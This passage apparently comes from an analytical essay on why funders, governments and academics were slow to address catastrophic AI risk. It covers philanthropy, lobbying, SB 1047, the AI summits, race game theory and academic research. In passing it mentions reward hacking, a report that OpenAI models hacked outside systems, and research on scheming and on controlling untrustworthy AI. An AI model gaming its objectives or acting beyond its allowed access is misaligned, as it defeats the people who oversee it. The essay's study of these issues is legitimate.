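Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, was the largest source of this money. Most of its funds came from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

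Much of its policy money went through established institutions. In 2019 it gave $55 million to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which Dataversity reported would be the largest American centre on AI and policy. In 2021 it added $42 million, bringing CSET's 2019–2025 funding to more than $100 million. By then, former CSET staff were working for Congress and the National Security Council, according to CSET.

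CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, went on to lead RAND, which later assessed catastrophic risks for the US government. The records of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures include six gifts to RAND for AI-related work since April 2023, totaling $32 million. Matheny could decide how to spend this money. Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $14 million for biosecurity.

The most controversial grants paid for people inside government. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks (summarised in Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related issue. Another fellow had come to Senator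 Richard Blumenthal's office straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay these salaries, but critics saw a conflict of interest and feared that the fellows would distract Congress from regulating present harms.

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* describes one such programme, run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service. It started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and received $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023. The institute replied that it takes no policy positions and that host offices direct the fellows' work. It had placed nine fellows with Republicans and six with Democrats, and some fellows had published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI.

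These fellows gave busy offices somebody who understood the subject, which should have shortened the delay. But they also made it easy to describe worry about AI as a billionaire's project, and free experts may have given Congress less reason to hire its own. The fellows can't have caused Congress's lack of in-house experts in the first place, though, because Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, twenty years before Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety.

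### Whether other funders stayed away

The main funder has itself provided some of the best evidence that its prominence had drawbacks. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures supply a large share of the field's philanthropic funding. It says a policy group's donors affect its influence, so a conservative group benefits from visibly conservative donors and a European one from European donors. Many of Coefficient Giving's best grantees don't want any single source to provide half or more of their budget. 80,000 Hours' *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* adds that many think tanks outside the United States, probably more than 20, don't want to appear influenced by an American organisation.

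This kind of limit can produce crowding in. If a group takes at most half its money from Good Ventures, each dollar from another donor lets it accept one more from Good Ventures, so the outside donor's c is −1. But this helps only groups that can find an outside donor.

There is less evidence that other foundations thought the field already had enough funding. Anyone who checked would have found it small. Philanthropists spent $9 billion to $15 billion on climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they spent on AI safety in 2024, by Coefficient Giving's estimate. But foundation staff may never have checked, and foundations rarely publish their reasons for not entering a field.

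New organisations may also have hired people who would otherwise have brought the subject into a university department or a ministry. MATS, a training programme that Open Philanthropy funded, reports that 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security. However, some of those alumni joined the US government, as did some former CSET staff, so the new organisations helped at least some people reach established institutions.

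The dates are the biggest problem for this explanation. Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that few philanthropists were involved in AI safety when Open Philanthropy started work on it in 2015. Bostrom had published his paper on existential risk 13 years earlier. The large foundations stayed away in the years between, even though there was so little philanthropic work on AI safety that, at any plausible rate of crowding out, it could have kept almost nobody out.

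Once the money was available, some established institutions, including Georgetown and RAND, accepted it despite its link with effective altruism. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation, the government's main funder of basic research, ran a $20 million programme on safe machine learning jointly with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The Hewlett Foundation, one of the large old American foundations, also supported CSET, although the $275,000 grant recorded in its *Georgetown University* was far smaller than Open Philanthropy's $100 million. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $450,000 for meetings of scientists on AI safety, all of it in 2025 and 2026.

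Governments also entered the field. Britain set up its AI taskforce in 2023, after philanthropists had funded the field for eight years. Coefficient Giving points out that the institute that grew out of the taskforce now works on methods for controlling untrustworthy AI that Redwood Research, a Coefficient Giving grantee, pioneered. The funder has an interest in describing its grants as seed funding, but in this case a government did take up the work.

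Co-funding has grown along with Coefficient Giving's own spending. The research group FAR.AI secured over $30 million in 2025 from several funders, including Schmidt Sciences and CSET, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). CSET's presence makes the funders less independent of one another than they appear. Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures across all its causes in 2025, over twice as much as the year before (Coefficient Giving, 2026). This growth is consistent with crowding in, but as evidence it has the same weakness as the earthquake example, since rapid progress in AI gave everybody a reason to spend more.

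Crowding out probably explains little of the delay before 2015 and not very much of the delay after. The field's link to one movement and one fortune hurt it more in policy work, where people ask who is paying, than in technical research.

### The collapse of FTX

In November 2022 the field lost its second-largest source of money. Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had set up the FTX Future Fund that February, and by September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety and other causes. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX went bankrupt the next day amid accusations of fraud, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried.

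This was a rough natural experiment, because the money disappeared for reasons unrelated to AI. If c was 0.7 and $100 million a year vanished, other funders should have replaced about $70 million of it. Established institutions did become much more active in the following year, when Britain created its taskforce and the National Science Foundation made the first awards from its joint programme.

Unfortunately, OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after the bankruptcy. Anyone who began funding AI safety in 2023 almost certainly knew about ChatGPT, whether or not they had noticed a gap in funding. The Future Fund had also existed for only nine months, hardly long enough for a cautious foundation to decide to leave a field, let alone return. Open Philanthropy was still funding the field, so effective altruists never left it.

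The collapse of FTX should also have made room for others by reducing the money from effective altruists, but the scandal should have made those others warier of the movement. If both effects were strong, they could have cancelled out, leaving no visible change. Pandemic preparedness is an imperfect comparison. It also lost FTX money and had no equivalent of ChatGPT, but governments had just lived through COVID-19, which gave them separate reasons to change their spending on it.

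### Advocates who seldom asked

A related complaint is that advocates spent too much time studying the problem and too little telling politicians about it. In May 2025 an American advocate who writes as Mass_Driver estimated that US work on AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. That February, Mass_Driver had met a member of Congress who didn't know that people can't simply inspect a language model to see how it works.

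The funders had a respectable reason to hold back, because they didn't know what to ask for. Berger and Oehlsen quote Luke Muehlhauser, who directed Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance. In 2020 he wondered whether stricter rules in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk, or increase it by favouring countries with lower safety standards. Open Philanthropy therefore paid for academic research, new institutions and training. This was sensible in 2020, but it meant that when politicians became interested three years later, many people had studied the subject but few had experience of lobbying.

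Some advocates also worried that warning governments would start a race. A government told that AI could overpower humanity may conclude that AI could overpower its enemies, and decide to build it first. Others were afraid of sounding extreme, and past ridicule gave them some reason to be.

The claim that nobody asked is too strong. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent its views to the White House in 2016, and witnesses discussed AI with the Lords committee on extreme risks in 2021. Officials listened both times but did little, so more requests at the time might not have achieved more.

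### What ControlAI found

In late 2024, ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, began writing to British parliamentarians it had never met and offering to brief them on the risk of extinction from AI. ControlAI (2026) says that when it started, "virtually no one" was raising that risk directly with lawmakers.

Leticia García Martínez gave most of the early briefings. After about 70 of them, she estimated that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through occasional use of chatbots (*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*). MPs typically had three to five staff, who spent much of their time on constituents' problems. One in three of the lawmakers agreed to support ControlAI's campaign statement in public.

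García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that by February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, and more than 100 parliamentarians had signed a statement containing the word "extinction". Staff and MPs had warned her at the start that nobody would sign it. The first ten signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began to introduce her to colleagues, much as Granovetter's model of people waiting for one another to act would predict.

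ControlAI now says that about half of the British lawmakers it briefs go on to support it. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. Two debates in the House of Lords and a series of Canadian parliamentary hearings followed the briefings.

ControlAI has an interest in these results, and the document that reports them also asks for donations. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza, gives a more detailed assessment, but it isn't independent either. Its writers disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. They count 125 signatories by May 2026, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and put the success rate of meetings at 48.5%. ControlAI says on its website that it has briefed "over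 100 members of Congress and staff", but they report that only 18 of these were members.

The assessment ranks ControlAI at or near the top of nine British campaigns for the speed at which it recruited parliamentarians, but the ranking depends on whether members of the House of Lords are counted. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year. ControlAI's supporters were split almost equally between the two houses, so it recruited roughly 47 MPs in 16 months, or 35 a year. However, the People's Pledge had a popular cause and famous backers, while ControlAI had about three people working on Parliament and no contacts there.

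The signatures are public, which makes them better evidence than an advocate's impression of how a meeting went. But lawmakers who accept a briefing from a stranger are probably more open to the message than those who ignore the email, so the success rate would fall if ControlAI briefed every lawmaker. The statement is also milder than ControlAI's own position. It says that experts and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a priority, adds that superintelligence would endanger national security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI, but it doesn't ask for a ban. Signing it counts as a mention on the five-level scale.

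The campaign does show that in 2025, two years after the open letters, many legislators had barely heard the argument, let alone rejected it. A fair number were willing to support action within weeks or months of hearing it. Advocates who thought that talking plainly about extinction would end the conversation were too pessimistic, at least by 2025.

It is much harder to say whether the same approach would have worked in 2010. García Martínez found she lacked the authority to make the case alone, so she showed parliamentarians the 2023 extinction statement and watched them read the list of signatories. She also credits the spread of deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. An advocate in 2010 would have had no such list to show, and MPs would have had no chatbot to try.

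Also, most of the people ControlAI reached did not run the government. lgonza counts at least 530 meetings about AI that British ministers held with the industry or its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

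## The case that competition outweighed the warnings

Another possible explanation of the delay is that governments understood the warnings well enough but decided that economic growth, or staying ahead of a rival country, mattered more. The hundreds of meetings that British ministers held with the AI industry fit this explanation. Companies may likewise have put profit ahead of the warnings. If so, better evidence or a more trusted messenger would have changed little.

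### Why rivals race when both would rather not

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to race to build superintelligence or hold back. Each pair of invented numbers in the table shows how good the outcome is for the first country and then for the second.

| | Second country holds back | Second country races |
|---|---|---|
| First country holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First country races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

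Both countries are better off if they both hold back (3 each) than if they both race (1 each). But the first country does better by racing whatever the second does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the second holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the second races. The same is true for the second country, so both race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because each country would gain by breaking its word.

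These payoffs leave out the danger. Suppose that if one or both countries race, there is a 10% chance of a loss of control, which gives each country a payoff of −16. Racing alone is then worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 2, which is less than the 3 from holding back together, so a country that is sure its rival will hold back should do the same. But if the rival races, holding back is worth −1.6 and racing −0.7, so a country that expects its rival to race should race too. On these numbers, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than about 47% likely to do so.

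If two countries doubt the warning, inspections alone achieve nothing, because each would rather race even if it knew the other had stopped. Inspections could end the race if both believe the warning. A government that fears both the technology and its rival should therefore be eager to find out whether such inspections are possible.

Companies have a similar problem, since one that pauses may lose customers, investors and staff to one that doesn't.

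### Lobbying in Washington

Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted 1,332 federal lobbyists working on AI in 2022 and 3,570 in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. OpenAI began lobbying only in 2023, when it spent $380,000 (PYMNTS, *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC*, 2025). In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier (POGO, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026). Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Eleven big technology companies spent more than $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, though that total covers every issue they lobbied on (Sludge, *AI Boom on K Street*, 2026).

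Much of this lobbying had nothing to do with catastrophe. An analysis by the research group OpenSecrets, in Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, found that the arms maker Lockheed Martin listed AI in the same item as hypersonic missiles and the F-35 fighter. That is not evidence of resistance to safety rules. The campaign to override state AI laws is more relevant, because states had passed some of the few binding rules on frontier AI. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026) describes that campaign as a dominant subject of AI lobbying in 2025.

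Truthout reports that groups that wanted tighter rules typically spent a few hundred thousand dollars a year or less, while a large military or technology company could spend millions. But POGO notes that some AI companies also favour more oversight, so these figures don't show how much was spent opposing it.

### Money in the 2026 elections

The same difficulty applies to campaign spending. By late September 2026, AI companies, their executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups linked to the industry, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats (Stan, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026).

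The two main networks disagreed about AI regulation. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. Its donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which had significant backing from Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards.

They fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million. Bores lost, but the side that wanted looser rules gained little, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The race drew more AI money than any other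 that cycle, and nearly two-thirds of it supported stricter rules.

The networks grew cautious after the primaries. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on such a race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. According to Stan, Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

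Election results can understate the effect of the money. The AI networks copied a model from the cryptocurrency industry, and *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) argues that the crypto committees get much of their power from lawmakers' fear of them. A legislator who sees $8 million spent against a colleague may quietly drop a bill, and nobody could count such cases. Still, most of the crypto and AI money in competitive races backed losers, so lawmakers now have less reason to fear the committees.

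### How California's SB 1047 changed

SB 1047 shows the effect of industry pressure more clearly than a spending total does. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024 to prevent AI from causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut a model down. In August, after months of objections from the industry, Wiener accepted several amendments.

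| Subject | Before the August amendments | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A new state agency for frontier models | No new agency |
| Penalties | The attorney general could seek them before any harm | Only after harm, or if a threat to public safety was imminent |
| Developer's duty | "Reasonable assurance" of safety | "Reasonable care" |
| False statements to the state | Possible criminal charges | Civil penalties only |

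In July, Anthropic had asked the state to drop the new agency and not to punish developers before any harm occurred. Wiener said the amendments dealt with the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. OpenAI argued that the bill could drive talent out of California and that the federal government should make the rules.

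The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He also argued on safety grounds that a law covering only the largest models could give the public false confidence, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

The companies clearly changed the bill, and Governor Newsom had their importance to California in mind when he rejected it. Their objections could still be right, because it is hard to judge whether a safety plan is adequate before anything has gone wrong, and a new agency might have done it badly. But the amendments mostly removed the state's means of acting before a disaster, which is when a law meant to prevent catastrophe has to work. A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their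 safety plans and report serious incidents.

### From Bletchley to the White House accord

The strategic side of the argument is clearest in what governments said at the AI summits. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, met with the European Union at Bletchley Park in England and signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. President Emmanuel Macron promoted €109 billion of investment in French AI at the same summit.

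AI had become more capable in those 15 months, so the evidence of danger had not weakened. Competition can explain the new tone, because three weeks before the summit the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that came close to the best American ones. But the United States had also just changed presidents, and not every government had lost interest in the danger. Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris declaration, but complained that it contained too little about national security.

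In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, and Musk and Altman publicly agreed. The next day President Donald Trump blamed such warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to ABC13 Houston's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins".

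On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal safety controls, a company team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Amodei signed but called it only "a start". Days later Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

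These statements don't fit the dilemma very well. A leader who thought a race might kill everyone, and who raced only for fear of China, should at least want to explore an agreement that both sides could verify. Trump rejected the warning by saying that the feared events wouldn't happen, although rivalry with China may have made it easier to reject. House Speaker Mike Johnson came closer to the dilemma when he asked for guardrails so that AI "doesn't run away" but worried about losing America's edge.

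Many in Congress may never have weighed extinction against growth. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a web page accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports the impression of an unnamed policy adviser. In June 2025, the adviser thought that Congress generally didn't believe the companies when they said they were working on superintelligence. This evidence is second-hand, and the page quotes no lawmakers, but it is consistent with what ControlAI found in Britain. A legislator who thinks the race is for better chatbots can support winning it without accepting any risk of extinction.

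### Doubt as a political tool

Companies could also have encouraged that disbelief. In 2018 the risk researcher Seth Baum warned that people might use doubt about superintelligence to hold off regulation, as tobacco firms had done with doubt about cancer. Baum thought the tactic could work even better for AI, because the people best able to judge the danger were often the ones building the technology, whereas the experts on cancer were not the people growing tobacco. Many AI researchers were already sincere sceptics, so companies could quote them without paying them. Nobody could safely settle the question by experiment, and some of the companies owned the platforms where people got their news.

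Baum accepted that the sceptics might be right. In 2018 he found no advertising campaigns and only hints of political motives, such as academics' desire to protect their field's reputation.

Since then the industry has organised and spent heavily against regulation, but there is little evidence that it has campaigned to cast doubt on the danger. Leading the Future argues for light rules and a single national standard, and its stated case doesn't depend on superintelligence being impossible or safe. The tobacco comparison would hold only if people who privately accepted the danger had paid for public denials, as internal documents eventually showed tobacco firms had. Nothing comparable has come to light about AI. Basu describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That is the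 closest parallel, but ignoring warnings, though serious, isn't a campaign to mislead the public.

Some companies have advertised the danger, which critics regard as a strategy. In its leaked share prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

### Why competition can't explain the early silence

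Industry pressure doesn't explain why the delay began, because it came later. Truthout reports that until the early 2010s only a handful of lobbyists mentioned AI in their federal filings, often just once a year. The number of organisations lobbying on AI passed 100 only in the late 2010s, partly because companies had begun to call their existing software AI. It tripled in 2023 and had reached 774 by 2025. For roughly the first 15 years after Bill Joy's article, companies had no need to lobby against rules on superintelligence, because hardly anyone was proposing them.

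Governments can want growth or military power without being lobbied, so the filings don't rule out strategic motives. But China didn't announce until 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2016, a White House report had given a different reason for setting the extinction argument aside, which was that general AI was probably decades away.

Lobbying is also partly a result of official interest. Companies hire lobbyists when legislators threaten to regulate them, and POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the Congress sitting in October 2026. Lobbying and government action both grew quickly after ChatGPT appeared. Competition therefore explains much better why so many responses since 2023 have stopped short of binding rules than why there were so few before.

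### Whether the race is a choice

Yoshua Bengio objects that the race is a choice. Governments can change the payoffs by agreeing on inspections and penalties for cheating. Saying that competition left everyone no choice can excuse people who never tried to negotiate. Jacob Coxon made a related point when he hoped that Chinese researchers, who see the same problems, would reach the same conclusion and agree to slow down together.

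The usual reply is that no single actor can end the race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states compete because no higher authority protects them, and that voluntary pauses by companies can't change this. They agree that a race endangers everyone, since a state that loses control of its AI threatens all the others, and one that keeps control could dominate them. But they expect states to hold back out of fear that rivals will sabotage any project that gets too far ahead.

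AI companies and the White House have each told the other to act. When the heads of AI companies asked for regulation in September 2026, David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council, replied that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". A company can fairly answer that its competitors, some of them Chinese, might not agree. Trump can less easily give that answer, because he had just held a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, when he turned down the calls for cooperation.

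## Academic disciplines

Most academic disciplines produced little serious work on catastrophic AI risk before 2010, even though competition and narrow mandates should have held universities back less than they did governments. AI researchers, who knew the technology best, at first suggested that the public had little to fear.

### AI researchers

In 2008, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional body, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. The president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Part of the panel's job was to respond to fears that people would lose control of intelligent machines, including fears of the rapid self-improvement that I. J. Good had called an "intelligence explosion". AAAI lists 25 panel members, including Sebastian Thrun, a pioneer of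 self-driving cars, and Andrew Ng, who later compared the danger to overpopulation on Mars. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were not on the panel.

Nineteen AI researchers met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. They said the meeting was less urgent than the biologists' because scientists in 1975 had just learned to modify genetic material and had paused their experiments, whereas AI researchers called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

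The panel wanted research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a clearer definition of an intelligence explosion to help judge how likely one was. But the group also suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". The chairs' report gives no estimate of that likelihood and doesn't explain why the members thought it was low. The panel was more willing to act early on misuse. It favoured investing in defences against AI attacks before any evidence of them appeared, although the chairs knew of no criminals or hostile governments using AI in this way.

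This was an inquiry on the five-level scale. It was apparently unfinished, since the report was still called an interim report when Horvitz and Selman (2012) reprinted it in a book.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a talk from about five years after the panel, Selman described a change of mind among "a good fraction of AI researchers". He recalled that in 2009 the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist. The main reason for the change was that machines had begun to see and hear. For decades researchers had built planning and reasoning methods on the assumption that something else would supply the perception, and now neural networks could. This surprised the many researchers who had given up on neural networks.

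In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller credit a 2016 paper co-written by Dario Amodei, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning philosophical worries into a technical agenda. One of its five problems was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, like the racing agent that went round in circles. Another was how to supervise a system when people can't check all its work. A doctoral student could run experiments on either problem without taking a position on human extinction.

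The big increase in AI safety papers came after ChatGPT's release. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a language model to read the title and abstract of every paper accepted at the three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of the total (nine papers) in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, and rose especially quickly between 2023 and 2024. However, many of them are only loosely connected to catastrophic risk. The largest group, 657 of 2,328, was about interpretability, or working out what happens inside a model. Only 34 were about scheming and deception, and nine were about controlling a model that might be untrustworthy.

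Most of the new authors came from outside the organisations that had long worked on AI safety. Five of the nine papers in 2019 had a link to a specialist safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The count misses some links, but the trend is hard to reconcile with the idea that effective altruists kept other researchers out.

### Philosophers

Philosophers can examine an argument without a machine to test it on, so they could have started studying catastrophic AI risk much earlier. Bostrom argued in *Futures*, a journal about long-term change, that machines had a substantial chance of outsmarting people within 50 years and that this possibility deserved serious attention. In 2003 he replied to five commentators in the same journal, in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*. One of them, Ellen Jenkins, agreed that the possibility deserved serious attention but had other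 objections.

The subject reached a wider philosophical audience in 2010, when David Chalmers, known for his work on consciousness, published *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. He restated Good's argument more rigorously and expected superintelligence within centuries unless something prevented it, such as a war or a decision to stop. He also discussed how to give such systems acceptable values and whether people could test them safely in a simulated world.

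Chalmers wrote the article after speaking at the 2009 Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky's institute organised. The advocates had therefore helped to bring in an eminent outsider. Chalmers (2012), in *The singularity*, replied to 26 contributions, including nine from academic philosophers and eight from AI researchers. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield (2012), in *The singularity*, offered what she called "reality checks". Dennett (2012), in *The mystery of David Chalmers*, admired the article's clarity but compared it to a detective story and called it a "cunningly devised intellectual trap".

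The lively response to Chalmers's article didn't make AI risk a normal subject in philosophy departments. The exchange appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, and much of the article was about whether a person could survive as a copy on a computer. Philosophers already had methods for that question, but they had no special skill at estimating how fast machines would improve.

Sceptical philosophers were just as slow to publish. As late as 2025, Swoboda and colleagues found hardly any scholarly work that made a careful case against existential risk from AI, although critics often argued against it in interviews and opinion pieces. Most philosophers seem not to have studied the argument for the risk. If many had studied it and found it unconvincing, more of them would probably have published a refutation.

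### Economists

Economists came to the subject by studying economic growth. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus, best known for his work on climate change, asked whether computers might soon make growth accelerate without limit. That could happen if computing easily replaced labour and other inputs. Nordhaus looked for early signs in the data, such as accelerating productivity and a rising share of income going to capital, and concluded that a singularity was not near. This was a serious test of whether machines were transforming the economy, but it provided little evidence about whether people could control them.

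In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones of Stanford imagined an AI that makes people 10% richer every year but each year has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and asked how long society should keep using it. In the simplest version, the value of life starts at 6, and each year's growth adds 0.1. The risk in the first year reduces it by 0.01 × 6 = 0.06, which is less than 0.1, so society should use the AI. But people have more to lose as life improves. After 40 years life is worth 10, the reduction reaches 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 a year, and society should stop. Over those 40 years the chance of extinction is 33%, and if people survive, they end up about 55 times richer.

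The answer changes drastically if the value people place on extra wealth falls more quickly. Under another standard assumption, Jones would stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. He also found that people should accept far more risk if AI could lengthen their lives.

An economist could have done this calculation in 2002, because it uses ordinary growth theory and needs no data about AI. But economists had no estimate of the probability of catastrophe that they trusted, and they still don't. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calls estimating this probability "a daunting task" and instead uses rough scenarios based on well-known people's guesses.

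### Scholars of international relations

Scholars of international relations had studied the danger of nuclear war for decades, so the subject should have been familiar to them. Yet one of the first formal models of an AI race came from Bostrom's institute at Oxford. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that each decide how much care to take, knowing that care slows them down and that a careless winner may cause a disaster. In the model, teams could be more dangerous when they knew their rivals' progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to cut corners.

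Allan Dafoe, a political scientist also at Bostrom's institute, set out a much broader programme in *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018). By then governments had begun to announce national AI strategies, which gave political scientists behaviour to study. It is much harder to study how states will compete for a technology when none has said it wants it.

### Sociologists of the AI safety community

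Science and technology studies examines how institutions and social interests shape scientific knowledge. Its scholars have mostly studied the people who worry about catastrophic AI risk, and many are critical of them.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines four activities: community building through online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. It concludes that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one community, whose activities reinforce its shared values and beliefs. It illustrates this with an imaginary student who joins a reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums and then takes a job building language models. Because members work in companies, universities and policy organisations, the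 community's ideas spread well beyond its forums.

The description is plausible, but Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, such as researchers who work on AI's present harms. Economics students also learn from like-minded teachers and may go on to advise governments. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers. The AI ethics community was almost as inward-looking, at 68.2%. These figures may exaggerate the divide, because 51% of authors with two or more papers had used terms from both fields.

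Other critics object to the subject itself. Burrell and Metcalf (2024), in *Introduction for the special issue of "Ideologies of AI"*, argue that the wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, want less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to how AI fits into society. These scholars usually study institutions and technologies that already exist. They could observe the AI safety community but not a superintelligence, which helps explain why they wrote more about the community than about the danger. Their work helps in judging how the community spreads its ideas, but it can't settle whether those ideas are true.

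### How many papers academics published

The size of the academic response depends greatly on what counts as relevant. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) searched OpenAlex, a large catalogue of scholarly work, for two phrases. For *Still a drop in the bucket*, ETO, a data project at Georgetown's CSET, used a much wider definition and trained a model to recognise anything broadly related to AI safety.

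| Count | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jehn and colleagues | Works containing "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk", up to July 2024 | 3,437, including some irrelevant ones |
| ETO | AI safety articles with English titles and abstracts, 2018–2023 | About 45,000, or 2% of AI research |
| Roytburg and Miller | Safety and ethics papers at 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | 6,442 of 102,329, or 6% |
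| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Safety papers at three conferences, 2019–2026 | 2,328 of 55,794, or 4% |

Philosophers also disagree about how to define AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends a simple definition that includes any research aimed at reducing harm from AI. That may be the best way to organise the field, but a count of AI safety research using this definition would include work on biased hiring software.

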